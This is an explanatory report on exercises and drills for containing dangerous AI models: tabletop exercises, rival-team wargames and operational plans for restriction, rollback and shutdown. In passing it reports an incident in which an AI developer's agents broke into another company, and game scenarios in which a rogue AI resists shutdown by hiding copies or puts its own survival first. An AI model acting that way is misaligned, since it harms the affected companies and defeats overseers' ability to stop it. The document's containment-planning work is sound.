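CISA used the first exercise to help write a playbook for AI security incidents. The second exercise tested a draft of that playbook, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. This time the participants included operators of critical infrastructure who were building AI into their operations. Cisco, a network equipment maker that took part, says the aim was to make sure the playbook was practical.

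Infrastructure operators can raise problems that a developer might miss. Suppose a water company uses an AI model to schedule its pumps. The developer may think withdrawing the model is the cautious choice, but the water company first needs to know whether its staff can still schedule the pumps by hand. If the draft includes a step for the developer to inform CISA but none for informing the water company, the company's representative is likely to notice.

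Using one exercise to collect problems and another to test the resulting plan is good practice, because gaps in a written procedure are easier to find when people have to follow it. An outsider judging how well this worked would want to know what the second group could not do with the draft and how CISA then changed it. When CISA announced the finished playbook, it said both exercises had helped refine it but gave no example of a change.

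### When the model is the danger

CISA's stated objectives for the two exercises are to find opportunities to share information, examine how companies respond to an AI incident with several stages, find weak points in company and government plans, and assess what companies and government need from each other. Examining companies' responses comes closest to testing containment. But the incidents are "cyber incidents involving an AI-enabled system", and in the Reston scenario the hackers have to get past the AI system.

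Security staff usually think of an attack on a computer system as a threat to its confidentiality, integrity or availability. An AI model faces all three threats, since a thief can copy its weights, a saboteur can tamper with its training data, and a flood of requests can make it unavailable. But a model can also be extremely dangerous when none of these things has happened.

| Incident | What the AI system is doing | What responders mainly have to do |
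|---|---|---|
| Hackers get past an AI email guard | Failing to stop an attack | Remove the hackers, then repair or replace the guard |
| Thieves copy the weights of a closed model | Possibly nothing unusual yet | Trace the copies and warn companies that might host them |
| Criminals use a model to break into hospitals | What its users ask | Restrict or withdraw the model |
| A developer's own agents break into another company | Acting outside the limits its developer set | Stop the agents and look for copies |

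The email break-in and the theft are attacks on an AI system, but in the hospital case nobody has attacked the model. The hospitals can report ordinary cyberattacks, but their reports may not mention the model, because the hospitals see the intrusion and not the tool behind it. RAND's FlowGPT scenario has the same structure. A government could become very good at handling the kind of incident that CISA rehearsed and still not know how to get FlowGPT restricted.

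A case of the last kind occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. A guide to reporting intrusions could have helped Hugging Face, but OpenAI had the separate problem of stopping its own agents.

The developer's incentives also differ. A call to CISA may bring help when hackers attack the developer's system, but it may lead to lawsuits and pressure to withdraw a profitable product when the developer's own model is the danger. Companies that share information freely in an exercise about hackers might be much slower to share evidence against themselves, so their cooperation in CISA's exercises is weak evidence that they would cooperate in withdrawing a model. A scenario could test this by making the developer's product the cause of the harm and giving the developer's team the incriminating logs an hour before anyone else.

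### A voluntary guide and the people who maintain it

CISA published the finished document in January 2025 as the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, after earlier calling it the AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook. In it, CISA asks companies that develop, provide or use AI to share information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, in enough detail for others to act on, and explains what it may do with that information.

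For the email break-in, useful information might include the message that fooled the guard, the version of the model the guard ran on and the time of the first intrusion. Another customer could then search its own mail for the same message. If the company reports only "an AI security incident", others can do little in response.

Sharing under the playbook is voluntary, which probably makes it easier for companies to join in, because they can speak to CISA without first working out whether they have to. But it also means the government can't count on hearing about the incidents that a developer would most like to keep quiet. Even a company that shares everything would need its own playbook for containment.

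CISA promised to update the playbook regularly. Six months later, in July 2025, its contract with the technology firm ICF expired before the Department of Homeland Security had renewed it, according to Cybersecurity Dive. One insider said the JCDC went from more than 100 ICF contractors, who might have helped with the updates, to 10. CISA said it was taking steps to avoid any effect on its operations, but declined to say what they were.

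The contractors wrote memos, arranged meetings and helped CISA keep up its relations with more than 100 other agencies. Such work keeps an organisation's contact list accurate, and the contacts were the main benefit Romans had described after the Reston exercise. If the people who knew whom to call have gone, the next incident may begin with the confusion that the exercise had cleared up.

Some of the responsibility has also moved to another department. The US government's AI Action Plan gives the standards institute NIST, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the lead in working with industry to add AI to existing incident response plans. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes the plan as covering what happens "if systems fail", which is broader than an attack by hackers and could include a model that has to be withdrawn. Raunak and Cihon, who work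 at NIST and CAISI, subtitled their May 2026 presentation "Sketching the Problem Space", which suggests the work was at an early stage nearly two years after the Reston exercise.

AI companies have continued to join government exercises, but some of these exercises may have little to do with stopping the companies' models. In April 2026 the US Army brought 14 senior executives from firms including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services to the Pentagon for a half-day tabletop exercise. Its purpose was to speed up the adoption of AI agents in cyber defence, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*. The Army may well need such agents, but if it comes to depend on them, withdrawing the model they run on will become harder, and a later exercise that tests this would have to include the units that would lose their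 defences.

### Planning for the day after a catastrophe

In October 2026, the news site Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. They expect the most likely catastrophe to be a cyberattack that cuts people off from their banks, the internet or even power and water. NDTV's account of the report, *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*, lists two ways the scenarios begin: a swarm of agents escapes from a company's internal test environment, or someone finds a new way to misuse a model that is already available.

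OpenAI confirmed part of this, according to Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. A spokesperson said the company holds "preparedness exercises", in which teams discuss and work through a range of scenarios, and does not treat these as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Many industry insiders told Axios that they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

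Much of the planning that Axios describes is political. The planners assume that the Democrats will do well in the midterm elections and move fast to shut down AI. They also expect the politicians to struggle, because Congress knows little about the technology, the economy depends heavily on investment in AI, and nobody can recall the open-weight models that people have already downloaded. The companies are mainly trying to educate members of Congress, since they want to influence the laws that would follow a disaster.

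A company may have good reasons to prepare for the debate over legislation that would follow an AI catastrophe. Badly informed legislators could pass a law that does nothing about the danger, and a company that has prepared may be able to explain why the law wouldn't work. But an exercise that starts after the catastrophe doesn't show whether the company could have stopped the model in time, because the organisers have already decided that containment failed or came too late.

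Rehearsing the aftermath and rehearsing containment also require different people and measures of success, so a company could be excellent at the first and very poor at the second. In a rehearsal of the aftermath, the communications director drafts a statement and the head of policy prepares the chief executive to testify. They succeed if the statement is accurate and the testimony withstands questioning. In a rehearsal of containment, an engineer tries to replace the deployed version of the model while someone else checks that the old version has stopped responding to requests.

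Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* compares the labs' reported planning for a catastrophe to the business continuity exercises that ordinary companies run. But a business continuity exercise is meant to keep the company operating, while the right response in a containment exercise may be to stop selling the company's main product. Participants who have practised only business continuity may look for ways to keep the service running when they should be withdrawing it.

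An exercise could usefully combine the two, because a real incident would. The same few executives might have to approve a withdrawal, calm the largest customers and answer a senator's call within the same hour. An organiser could have the senator call just as the engineers ask for permission to withdraw the model, and time how long the engineers wait for an answer. A wait of twenty minutes would show the company that somebody else needs the authority to decide.

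### A rule for pausing agents

OpenAI has described one containment procedure in enough detail to show what rehearsing it might involve. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that the company changed its response system after its agents broke into Hugging Face. An AI system monitors the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and alerts staff if an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. The responders must then pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

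Under this rule, an engineer who can't tell whether an agent is attacking something has enough reason to pause it. An ordinary procedure would require a justification for pausing, so the engineer might keep investigating for hours. RAND's Robot Insurgency groups had no such rule when they were arguing over who was behind the attack.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, a team that followed the 30-minute rule would have had plenty of time. But OpenAI made this claim knowing what the agents had done, and the claim covers only detection. It does not show whether the responders would have believed the alert, whether they had the access they needed or whether all the agents would have stopped.

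A drill could test those steps. The organisers might set a harmless agent to imitate an attack at a weekend, without warning the responders, and measure how long they take to stop it. The organisers would need to repeat the drill and mix in real false alarms, because a team that has dismissed forty false alarms may dismiss the next alert in two minutes. If that alert is real, the 30-minute limit offers no protection.

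OpenAI aims in the longer term to have fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe problems. Automation could remove the wait for a person, but staff would still need to practise for shutdowns that fail or stop the wrong thing. People who are willing to pause an agent under the 30-minute rule might still hesitate to withdraw a model, because a withdrawal could interrupt thousands of businesses, whereas a paused agent can resume after half an hour with little harm done.

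Customers can rehearse some measures too. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs for its work. Salesforce says an order to halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it. A customer could test this claim on a replica of its own systems, and would probably also learn which parts of its business stop when the agent does.

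A written commitment to hold exercises can make them less dependent on the enthusiasm of whoever runs the safety team. Anthropic has made one. *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025), an assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, lists incident readiness exercises and mandatory risk assessments among the requirements of Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so the assessment may not describe its present commitments.

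How useful a company's promise to run exercises is depends on which incidents they cover and who takes part. A company could rehearse the theft of its weights every three months and never practise withdrawing a deployed model. If the security team rehearses alone, it can learn how quickly it reaches the executive who approves withdrawals, but not what she would decide.

### What companies know and what they tell

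Company staff can correct mistaken assumptions during an exercise. If a minister in a FlowGPT session asks for a rollback within the hour, for example, an engineer from the developer could tell him that the older version has the same fault, or that a cloud partner also serves the model and has nobody on duty at night. Without that information, the cabinet might spend the rest of the session planning around a measure that would not work.

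She might be wrong, or she might hold back. At Reston, companies sat with their competitors, their potential customers, the FBI and the Department of Justice, so it would have been awkward for a company to admit that its rollback procedure had never worked. Staff may find it easier to be frank in an internal exercise, but no outsider is there to notice what the company takes for granted.

Very little of what participants learn reaches the public. In CISA's announcement of the Reston exercise, ten participating companies praise it and none mentions a specific fault it exposed, which is unsurprising in a press release issued the next day. But the Cabinet Office's suspicion of exercises that go perfectly applies to public accounts too, since the companies could have made the same statements whether the exercise found serious problems or none.

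Axios wrote at the time that CISA had not disclosed the simulated incident, and called this standard practice for tabletop exercises. CISA later put the scenarios from the series on its website, so other organisations can run them with their own staff. The scenarios show what participants faced, but not how long they took to call the government or whether they agreed on what to do.

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A detailed after-action report could show an attacker which procedure fails at night, and participants who expect publication may say less. But a company could disclose with little risk when it held the exercise, which measure it tested, whether staff knew about it beforehand, how long they took and whether it has fixed what went wrong. Outsiders know from the spokesperson's statement only that teams meet and discuss scenarios. If OpenAI reported that its responders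 had paused a test agent within 30 minutes in nine out of ten unannounced drills, outsiders would have some evidence that the rule works.

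## Longer wargames with rival developers and states

A company that withdraws a dangerous model can lose customers to a competitor whose model stays on sale, and a government that orders the withdrawal may worry that a rival state will get ahead. Participants can raise these worries in RAND's two-hour sessions, but they all advise the same government. A wargame with rival teams adds players who gain when another team stops a model.

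Suppose one team plays a developer whose best model has begun to ignore instructions. If the team withdraws the model for repairs, its competitor can overtake the team on the next turn. The game therefore tests whether players are willing to contain a model, as well as whether they can think of a way to do it. It is a weaker test of whether their plan would work, because a facilitator or a dice roll usually decides that.

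### How Intelligence Rising works

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes several years of running one such game, Intelligence Rising. Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge tried out the idea in 2017, and the game began as free-form role play in 2018. The team gave it fixed rules in 2019 and moved it online in 2020. They call it a tabletop exercise, but it is also a wargame because it has rival teams.

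Two teams play states, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers about two years. The teams choose their moves without knowing the others' choices, and may keep some moves secret. Each team takes two policy actions, in which it can attempt almost anything, and divides its research capacity among projects on a "technology tree", a chart of which advances lead to which. The facilitator then resolves all the moves at once, using dice and each team's scores for budget and for military, cyber and "soft" power.

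A government has only two policy actions, so if it uses one to investigate a suspect model, it has one left for everything else, including getting re-elected.

The top technology in the tree is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it must roll dice to find out whether it is safe. Each team that deploys it rolls separately, and one bad roll can lead to a bad ending for everyone. If each system had an 80 per cent chance of being safe, for example, the chance that all of them were safe would be 64 per cent with two systems and 51 per cent with three.

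The study covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which lasted about four and a half hours each. Most had eight to twelve players, but five games at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk, had 20 to 60. Four of the other groups came from AI companies, and most of the rest came from universities, training courses and think tanks. The study's list of groups has no category for government bodies, although three groups are labelled only as "other". At least 39 games included players with expert knowledge of AI, so the players were better qualified to portray an AI developer than a government cabinet.

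The findings are the shared recollections of three facilitators. The team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game, but has forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated, gave each of the three a document with the forms from their own games. Each facilitator listed answers to three questions: what policymakers need to know, what patterns recurred in play, and how their own views had changed. They then met to group the answers.

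The facilitators wrote their lists separately, so they couldn't influence one another at that stage. But the three had been sharing lessons for years, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The method also produces few counts. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that something happened "in quite a few games", a reader can't tell whether they mean eight or twenty.

### Nobody waited at the end

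No team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Many of the players already knew about AI safety, and those playing companies had often spent earlier turns telling governments how important safety was. As they neared radically transformative AI, companies tended to ignore safety until very late or try to get governments to share the cost.

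The rules may explain part of this. Teams often reached radically transformative AI on the final turn, when a company that waits has no later turn in which to deploy a safer version and so doesn't win. A real developer can wait six months and still release its model. An organiser could test this explanation by not telling players which turn is the last and counting how many teams then wait.

The players were also deciding whether to release a system, rather than whether to contain one already in use. A developer with a deployed model may have stronger evidence of harm, such as a hospital's report of a break-in, but it also has customers to lose. The games don't show which would matter more to players.

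Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that games often ended better when players paused development before reaching the most advanced systems, though they add that such caution is perhaps less realistic. A company that pauses with several turns left gives up less than one about to win, and has time to persuade its rival to pause too. Developers therefore have a reason to agree on the conditions for stopping a model well before any of them is close to a decisive lead.

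Governments mostly reacted to problems that companies had already created. Sometimes they took strong action on safety early, then moved on to other goals. American teams often partnered with companies, but the company usually kept the final decision on deployment. A government could therefore pay for a model without gaining the authority to stop it.

The designers built the game to make companies race ahead unless governments acted early, so the governments' slowness is partly a product of the rules. Players also rarely made audits of AI companies a priority, which is more informative because they could have spent a policy action on one.

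### Broken treaties and stolen weights

A developer might be more willing to stop a model if its rivals stopped too. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or to develop AI jointly, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply or try to cheat. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. In an example from the study, Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance the most capable AI until the safety research is complete, but secretly continues to advance it.

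Cheating was harder when the teams had put more effort into verification. For containment, each developer would need a way to check that the other's model is really off, such as sending engineers to inspect the other's servers. Companies would be reluctant to allow this, because inspections could expose trade secrets.

Theft makes the problem worse. Teams very commonly stole model weights or research secrets, and the victims often found out only late in the game. If a rival state has a copy of the weights, the developer may refuse to shut down its own copy, since the rival would then have the only working one.

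In quite a few games, the team in second place attacked the leader to keep it from reaching radically transformative AI. Such an attack could stop a dangerous system that its developer refused to stop, but the attackers' main motive was fear of losing, which would equally be a reason to attack a safe system. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say military conflict never improved the final stage of a game, and they became much more worried about a war over AI after running the games.

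### Unplugging the servers too late

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems help build their successors and become superhuman by the end of 2027. *AI 2027* drew on roughly 25 tabletop exercises, according to a teaching walkthrough of the scenario. The project has also turned the scenario into a game in which someone plays the AI.

In one game, that player was Steven Adler. His account, *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, describes a dozen people around a conference table, including a US president, the president's chief of staff and one person playing the whole AI safety community. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, during which the AI became more capable. A dice roll determined the AI's values. Adler's character was not evil, but it would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity.

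Adler, who played the AI, could respond to an attempted shutdown, but he points out that his plans were probably worse than those of a real superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. A group that outwits him may therefore learn little about whether it could contain such a system.

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* is a player's account of another exercise based on *AI 2027*, held in Washington with AI experts and current or former government officials. The AI openly went rogue, and the players agreed on an international shutdown and unplugged all the servers. They still lost, because the shutdown took a few months and by then a very capable copy of the AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere.

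The length of the rounds may have contributed to this defeat. If the game ran at the same pace as Adler's, a delay of a few months could have been a single round, and the players had no way to act within hours. A game with such long rounds can test what players do if the early response fails, but not a procedure like OpenAI's rule for pausing agents within 30 minutes.

The game ended before anyone played out the final stage. The defeat was partly the players' forecast, since they largely agreed at the end that the hidden AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else. They had also switched off other AIs that might have helped to fight it, a risk that RAND's Robot Insurgency groups had foreseen.

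One game can't show how often players would shut down a suspect model. To estimate that, the organisers could run several games and record when players first had evidence of a problem, which measure they chose and how many rounds they took to act. They could also record rollbacks separately from shutdowns, because players who fear losing their lead may be more willing to go back to an older model than to have none running.

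### An ambiguous report from a laboratory

On 8 April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, ran an exercise in which players, unlike those in the Washington game, could not be sure whether the AI had gone rogue. It took place alongside a symposium on emerging technologies at Johns Hopkins University's school of international studies. According to the institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), participants played US bodies, such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign powers, including China.

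The scenario began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. Later injects added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and a possible Chinese discovery of AGI, which make it harder to decide what to do about the laboratory. If its model is out of control, the government has a strong reason to stop the model. But if China may have AGI, some officials will want the laboratory to keep working, and if a foreign state planted the first report, stopping the model could be what that state wanted.

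The teams debated how to verify the intelligence, what response would be proportionate, how to contain the system and what the law allowed. The institute's account omits the number of players and their decisions, so it is evidence of which questions are hard but not of whether officials would act on an uncertain report. It also does not mention anyone playing the laboratory, which would be best placed to say whether the model was still under control.

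One attendee, Peter Huang, said there was no plan or manual for any of these contingencies and that it seemed impossible to write one that would cover them all. He is probably right about a complete manual, but a short one could still help by listing who calls the laboratory, which logs to ask for, and which measures officials can request while they check the report. For instance, temporarily restricting the model's tools would be less disruptive than a shutdown if the report turned out to be false.

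### Five futures in Ottawa

Two weeks earlier, on 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held a full-day workshop with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. Participants received a background paper beforehand and considered five ways that AI might develop by 2030, according to Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios*.

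| Scenario | State of AI in 2030 | Main response proposed |
|---|---|---|
| AI stall | About as capable as in 2025, but easier to control | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious precipice | Advanced and mostly controllable, but society has become vulnerable | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | Cooperate internationally to reduce the risk of war |
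| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Cooperate internationally so that it serves humanity |
| Rogue superintelligence | One or more that nobody can control | Cooperate internationally to prevent its development |

This was a discussion of possible futures, not a wargame, and it produced recommendations rather than crisis decisions. The main recommendation was that governments should start preparing now for the full range of scenarios, including AGI or superintelligence within five years.

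The proposed response to a rogue superintelligence is prevention. That scenario assumes the system is uncontrollable, which leaves little room to ask whether someone could have contained it earlier. The precarious precipice scenario is more useful for studying containment. In a society that relies heavily on AI, withdrawing a faulty model could stop essential services even if the developer acts at once. Participants recommended identifying areas, such as critical infrastructure, where governments may need to limit the use of AI. Such limits would also make it less disruptive to withdraw a model later.

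Canada is in a different position from the superpowers that feature in most wargames. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that avoiding the worst risks will probably require cooperation among all the governments with jurisdiction over the most advanced AI companies. They advise other governments to start work on agreements that those governments could join later. A wargame could test how much this would help by having one team play a country that depends on a foreign model but has no authority over its developer.

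### Language models as stand-in players

Because games like these need many busy people, organisers can repeat them only a few times. Language models could play some or all of the roles. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform from In-Q-Tel, a technology investor that works with the CIA. Snow Globe can run entire games automatically and write injects that respond to what players do, whereas RAND wrote its second turns in advance. In-Q-Tel had already used Snow Globe to explore responses to AI incidents.

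In April 2025, six people played a geopolitical game with AI assistants that had different temperaments, such as "pacifist" and "aggressor". Three-quarters of those surveyed said their assistant had suggested an option they hadn't considered. This supports using a model as an adviser but is weak evidence that it can replace a minister or chief executive. In earlier tests, the small model Mistral 7B often leaned towards negotiation even when its assigned character should not have, and the larger GPT-3.5 did so less.

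Newer models behaved very differently when Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three leading ones play nuclear crises against one another, an experiment discussed in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026). Tactical nuclear weapons featured in 95 per cent of the games. Neither this experiment nor the one with the negotiators shows how people would have played the same games.

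An article in War on the Rocks argues that it is fairer to compare AI players with human players than with perfect play, since humans have quirks too. To apply that standard to containment, researchers could give human teams and language models the same scenario, in which they have deployed a suspect model and a rival is close behind, and compare how often each withdraws the model. Until then, a thousand automated games may mostly repeat one model's habits. They could still help organisers find loopholes in the rules before people play.

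### Referees, rules and stakes

The three facilitators of Intelligence Rising helped design the game, ran it, ruled on the outcome of players' moves and wrote up the lessons. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that this could push the story in particular directions. A facilitator who expects treaties to fail might unintentionally make cheating a little too easy, then count the broken treaty as a lesson. An outside observer could check for this by recording each ruling.

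Players' beliefs about the people they portray also affect the results. Teams playing China tended to take AI safety at least as seriously as teams playing the United States, but most players came from Europe or the United States, so this reflects how they imagine Chinese leaders and is poor evidence of what those leaders would do. Even American players found it hard to switch between playing presidents of different parties.

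A game that presents AI development as a race may also encourage racing. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports a worry that this framing will push companies towards dangerous choices. Intelligence Rising may have this effect even though it shows players how races go wrong, because they spend an afternoon trying to win one.

As in RAND's sessions, players don't risk real money or their careers, and it's unclear which way this biases the results. They may be more willing to withdraw a product than they would be in a real crisis, but also more willing to take risks that endanger the world.

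Gruetzemacher and colleagues want other teams to build their own games and compare the lessons. One of these teams could keep the rivalry but change the rules that favour a last-minute rush, for example by letting a developer that withdraws a model return to the market two turns later. If players still refused to stop, the rules of Intelligence Rising would be a less convincing explanation for their refusal.

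## Operational drills of restriction, rollback and shutdown

Operational drills test whether staff can withdraw a model, either on the live service or on a replica. To withdraw a deployed model, a developer has to change settings on many machines, some of which belong to other companies, while customers are using the service. Wargames don't test this work because a team can withdraw a model by announcing that it has done so.

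In 2023, when there was very little public work on stopping a model after release, O'Brien and colleagues listed twenty measures, from blocking a single user to destroying the model and the systems around it. Agents have become much more common since then, but the list still covers most of what a developer can do. In general, the more drastic measures stop more harm but interrupt more lawful work, and every measure leaves something beyond the developer's control.

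### Blocking accounts and tightening filters

Blocking an account cuts off one customer without interrupting anyone else's service. If a handful of accounts are behind the hospital break-ins, blocking them may be enough. Blocking works less well when the criminals use the model through another company's product, because the developer may see only that company's account. O'Brien and colleagues point out that finding the individual users may require that company to check who they are and share the information with the developer. Otherwise the developer must either leave the criminals connected or cut off everyone who uses the product.

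Responders may also have a reason to delay a block. Defenders against cyberattacks sometimes leave an intruder connected to learn who it is and how to keep them out. A playbook could limit how long responders may wait, since targets such as hospitals remain under attack in the meantime.

An allowlist admits only named customers. A developer can draw one up quickly only if it already holds the relevant facts about its customers. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. In a drill, a developer could look for similar gaps by asking engineers to exclude customers by country, industry and contract type, and noting which of these they can do.

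Filters automatically check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous, such as code that resembles malware. Tighter filters can stop unidentified criminals, but they also affect people with good reasons to ask. A hospital's security staff may send the model much the same questions as the people attacking the hospital. In Fable 5, according to Perez, the filters passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, so users could still get an answer.

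Engineers can test a stricter filter setting on a replica of the service, using stored requests, before they apply it to the live service. They need to count the lawful requests it blocks as well as the harmful ones it misses, because a filter that blocks everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

Blocks and filters cannot retrieve what the model has already produced. O'Brien and colleagues write that if a user has obtained and circulated the design for a pathogen, disabling the account comes too late for that incident, though further restrictions may prevent another.

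### Switching off tools

If the developer switches off an agent's tools, the model can still answer questions but can no longer send an email or run code itself.

*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), Apollo Research's playbook for loss of control, distinguishes between an AI system's affordances and its permissions. Affordances are the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, and permissions are what it is authorised to do with them. For example, an agent may have access to a mailbox but permission only to read it. The playbook recommends giving a system only the permissions its task requires, mainly as prevention, but this would also help responders. If reading and sending are separate permissions, an engineer can stop every agent from sending mail while customers keep using the agents to sort their inboxes.

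Switching off tools in the middle of a job can cause harm. For example, an agent might have cancelled a patient's old appointment but not yet booked the new one. Responders therefore have to decide whether to let jobs finish based on what the agents are doing, since it is sensible to let an agent finish a booking but not a break-in.

Work that the agent has already handed to other systems may also continue. The agent may have placed an order with a supplier, scheduled a program on a customer's server or sent instructions to another company's agent. Perez warns that stopping the activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere. If the customer operates some of the tools, the developer can stop the model from requesting an action but can't cancel the passwords that the customer's software uses.

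An organiser could test whether switching off an agent's tools also stops the programs it has started. On a replica of the deployed system, the organiser would give the agent a long, harmless job, switch off its tools halfway through, and check an hour later for anything still running. Engineers who checked only the agent would probably report success, even if a program it had scheduled was still copying files.

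### Rolling back and withdrawing the model

A rollback is most useful when a new version has introduced the fault. Customers keep a service, but their products may not work properly with the older model. If it accepts less text at once, for instance, a law firm's long contracts may no longer fit. A rollback also doesn't remove faults that were already in the older model. In a hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, a company shuts down a dangerous model and refuses to replace it with any earlier model until it has tested whether the earlier models share the dangerous behaviour.

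Those tests take time, so a developer would do better to choose the fallback version in advance and keep testing it. The choice can go out of date because users may have found new ways past the old model's safeguards since it was last offered, and the company may now be using its machines for the newer model. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, recommends a rollback plan and a way to turn features off, but Perez notes that this is only guidance. A drill could test much more than whether the old version's file still exists by requiring engineers to load it, attach the current filters and serve a realistic number of requests.

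Withdrawing a model stops misuse through the developer's own service even if nobody knows which users are responsible, but it also stops all lawful use there. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that the developer contact safety-critical customers first, such as the makers of mental health apps, and help them switch to their fallbacks. They also warn that service contracts may promise a minimum uptime. Unless such a contract makes an exception for emergencies, the developer could face pressure to restore a dangerous model early.

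Developers cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded, and they may miss a cloud partner's copy of the model. To find out which services are still running, someone outside the response team can send test requests through every route customers use, including the app, the API, the partner's service and products built by other companies. The drill's timer should run until all of these requests fail. Engineers can rehearse restoring service in the same drill, because a hurried restoration could reintroduce the fault. Anthropic restored access to its two models in stages, after training a filter that blocked the known way around their safeguards.

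### Stopping computing clusters

If software controls fail, the developer or its cloud host can halt the machines or cut their power. This stops every copy of the model on those machines, but not copies on machines that nobody has identified. It also stops any other work the machines are doing, and may stop the monitoring system or destroy temporary records that investigators need.

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that most AI deployments, particularly the large ones, run on clusters owned by cloud companies. The developer therefore often needs the cloud company to cut the power. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a guide for developers, suggests a direct line to the cloud operator, who would physically shut down the hardware at the developer's request. The operator would have to verify the caller's identity, because an impostor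 could otherwise take a large service offline. A drill could include both a genuine call at night and one from an impostor.

Cloud companies can also act where the developer cannot. If someone runs a downloaded model on rented machines, the cloud company may be able to identify the customer and stop the machines. O'Brien and colleagues want governments and cloud companies to have a dedicated communication line for such cases. This would not help with a model that criminals run on their own computers.

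Few companies would cut the power to a busy data centre for practice, but they can rehearse a shutdown on an isolated cluster running a test model. The result would be weak evidence about a larger emergency, because a team that can stop one cluster in ten minutes may have no list of the others it would need to stop. Gruetzemacher sorts containment into three classes. The lowest disrupts at most a single data centre, the next shuts down particular clusters, cloud regions or networks, and the highest shuts down critical infrastructure such as power. He expects few incidents to fall just above the lowest class, because a system that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread to many.

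### Automatic stops and authorised ones

Some failures happen too quickly for people to meet and decide on a response. O'Brien and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. Gruetzemacher proposes two kinds of response. Circuit-breakers act automatically when a measurement crosses a limit, as stock exchanges do when they halt trading in a crash, and are designed to reset quickly. Escalating measures need authorisation from progressively more senior people and stay in force until responders have verified that the danger is over.

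Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers for accidental losses of control and escalation for adversarial ones. But responders may not know at first which kind they face, and many emergencies with deployed models are not losses of control at all. It may be more practical to choose between the two by how much harm a false alarm would do. Software could reasonably pause a tool without human approval, but a faulty sensor should not be enough to withdraw a whole model. Because of the harm a false alarm could do, Gruetzemacher considers circuit-breakers generally unsuitable for shutting down critical infrastructure.

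One of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases combines the two and would make a good script for a drill. In the middle of the night, a model begins giving answers unrelated to customers' requests. When customers have marked more than 3 per cent of answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic limit cuts off everyone except a small group of essential users. Security staff investigate and by 5 a.m. suspect an attack. The chief executive and head of security are asleep, so the team leader consults the playbook and orders a full shutdown on her own authority.

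The 3 per cent limit is the kind of threshold that many plans lack. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds in the industry's safety frameworks for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. A developer setting a limit also needs to know how often it would cause a false alarm, which engineers could estimate by replaying several months of past traffic. If ordinary bad days reach 3 per cent every fortnight, staff will probably raise the limit or switch it off.

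Gruetzemacher wants circuit-breakers to fail safe, so that the system disconnects if the circuit-breaker breaks. A very capable model might resist or work around a stop, which is another reason to keep the mechanism outside the model's control. A drill can test the fail-safe by disabling the circuit-breaker on a replica and checking that the service goes down. Operators of essential services would need to take part, because a broken circuit-breaker would cause them an outage even when nothing else is wrong.

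### Little public evidence of drills

There is almost no public evidence that any developer or government has drilled restriction, rollback or shutdown on live or replica systems. CISA's exercises with companies and RAND's with officials were discussions. OpenAI's "preparedness exercises", as its spokesperson described them, are also discussions.

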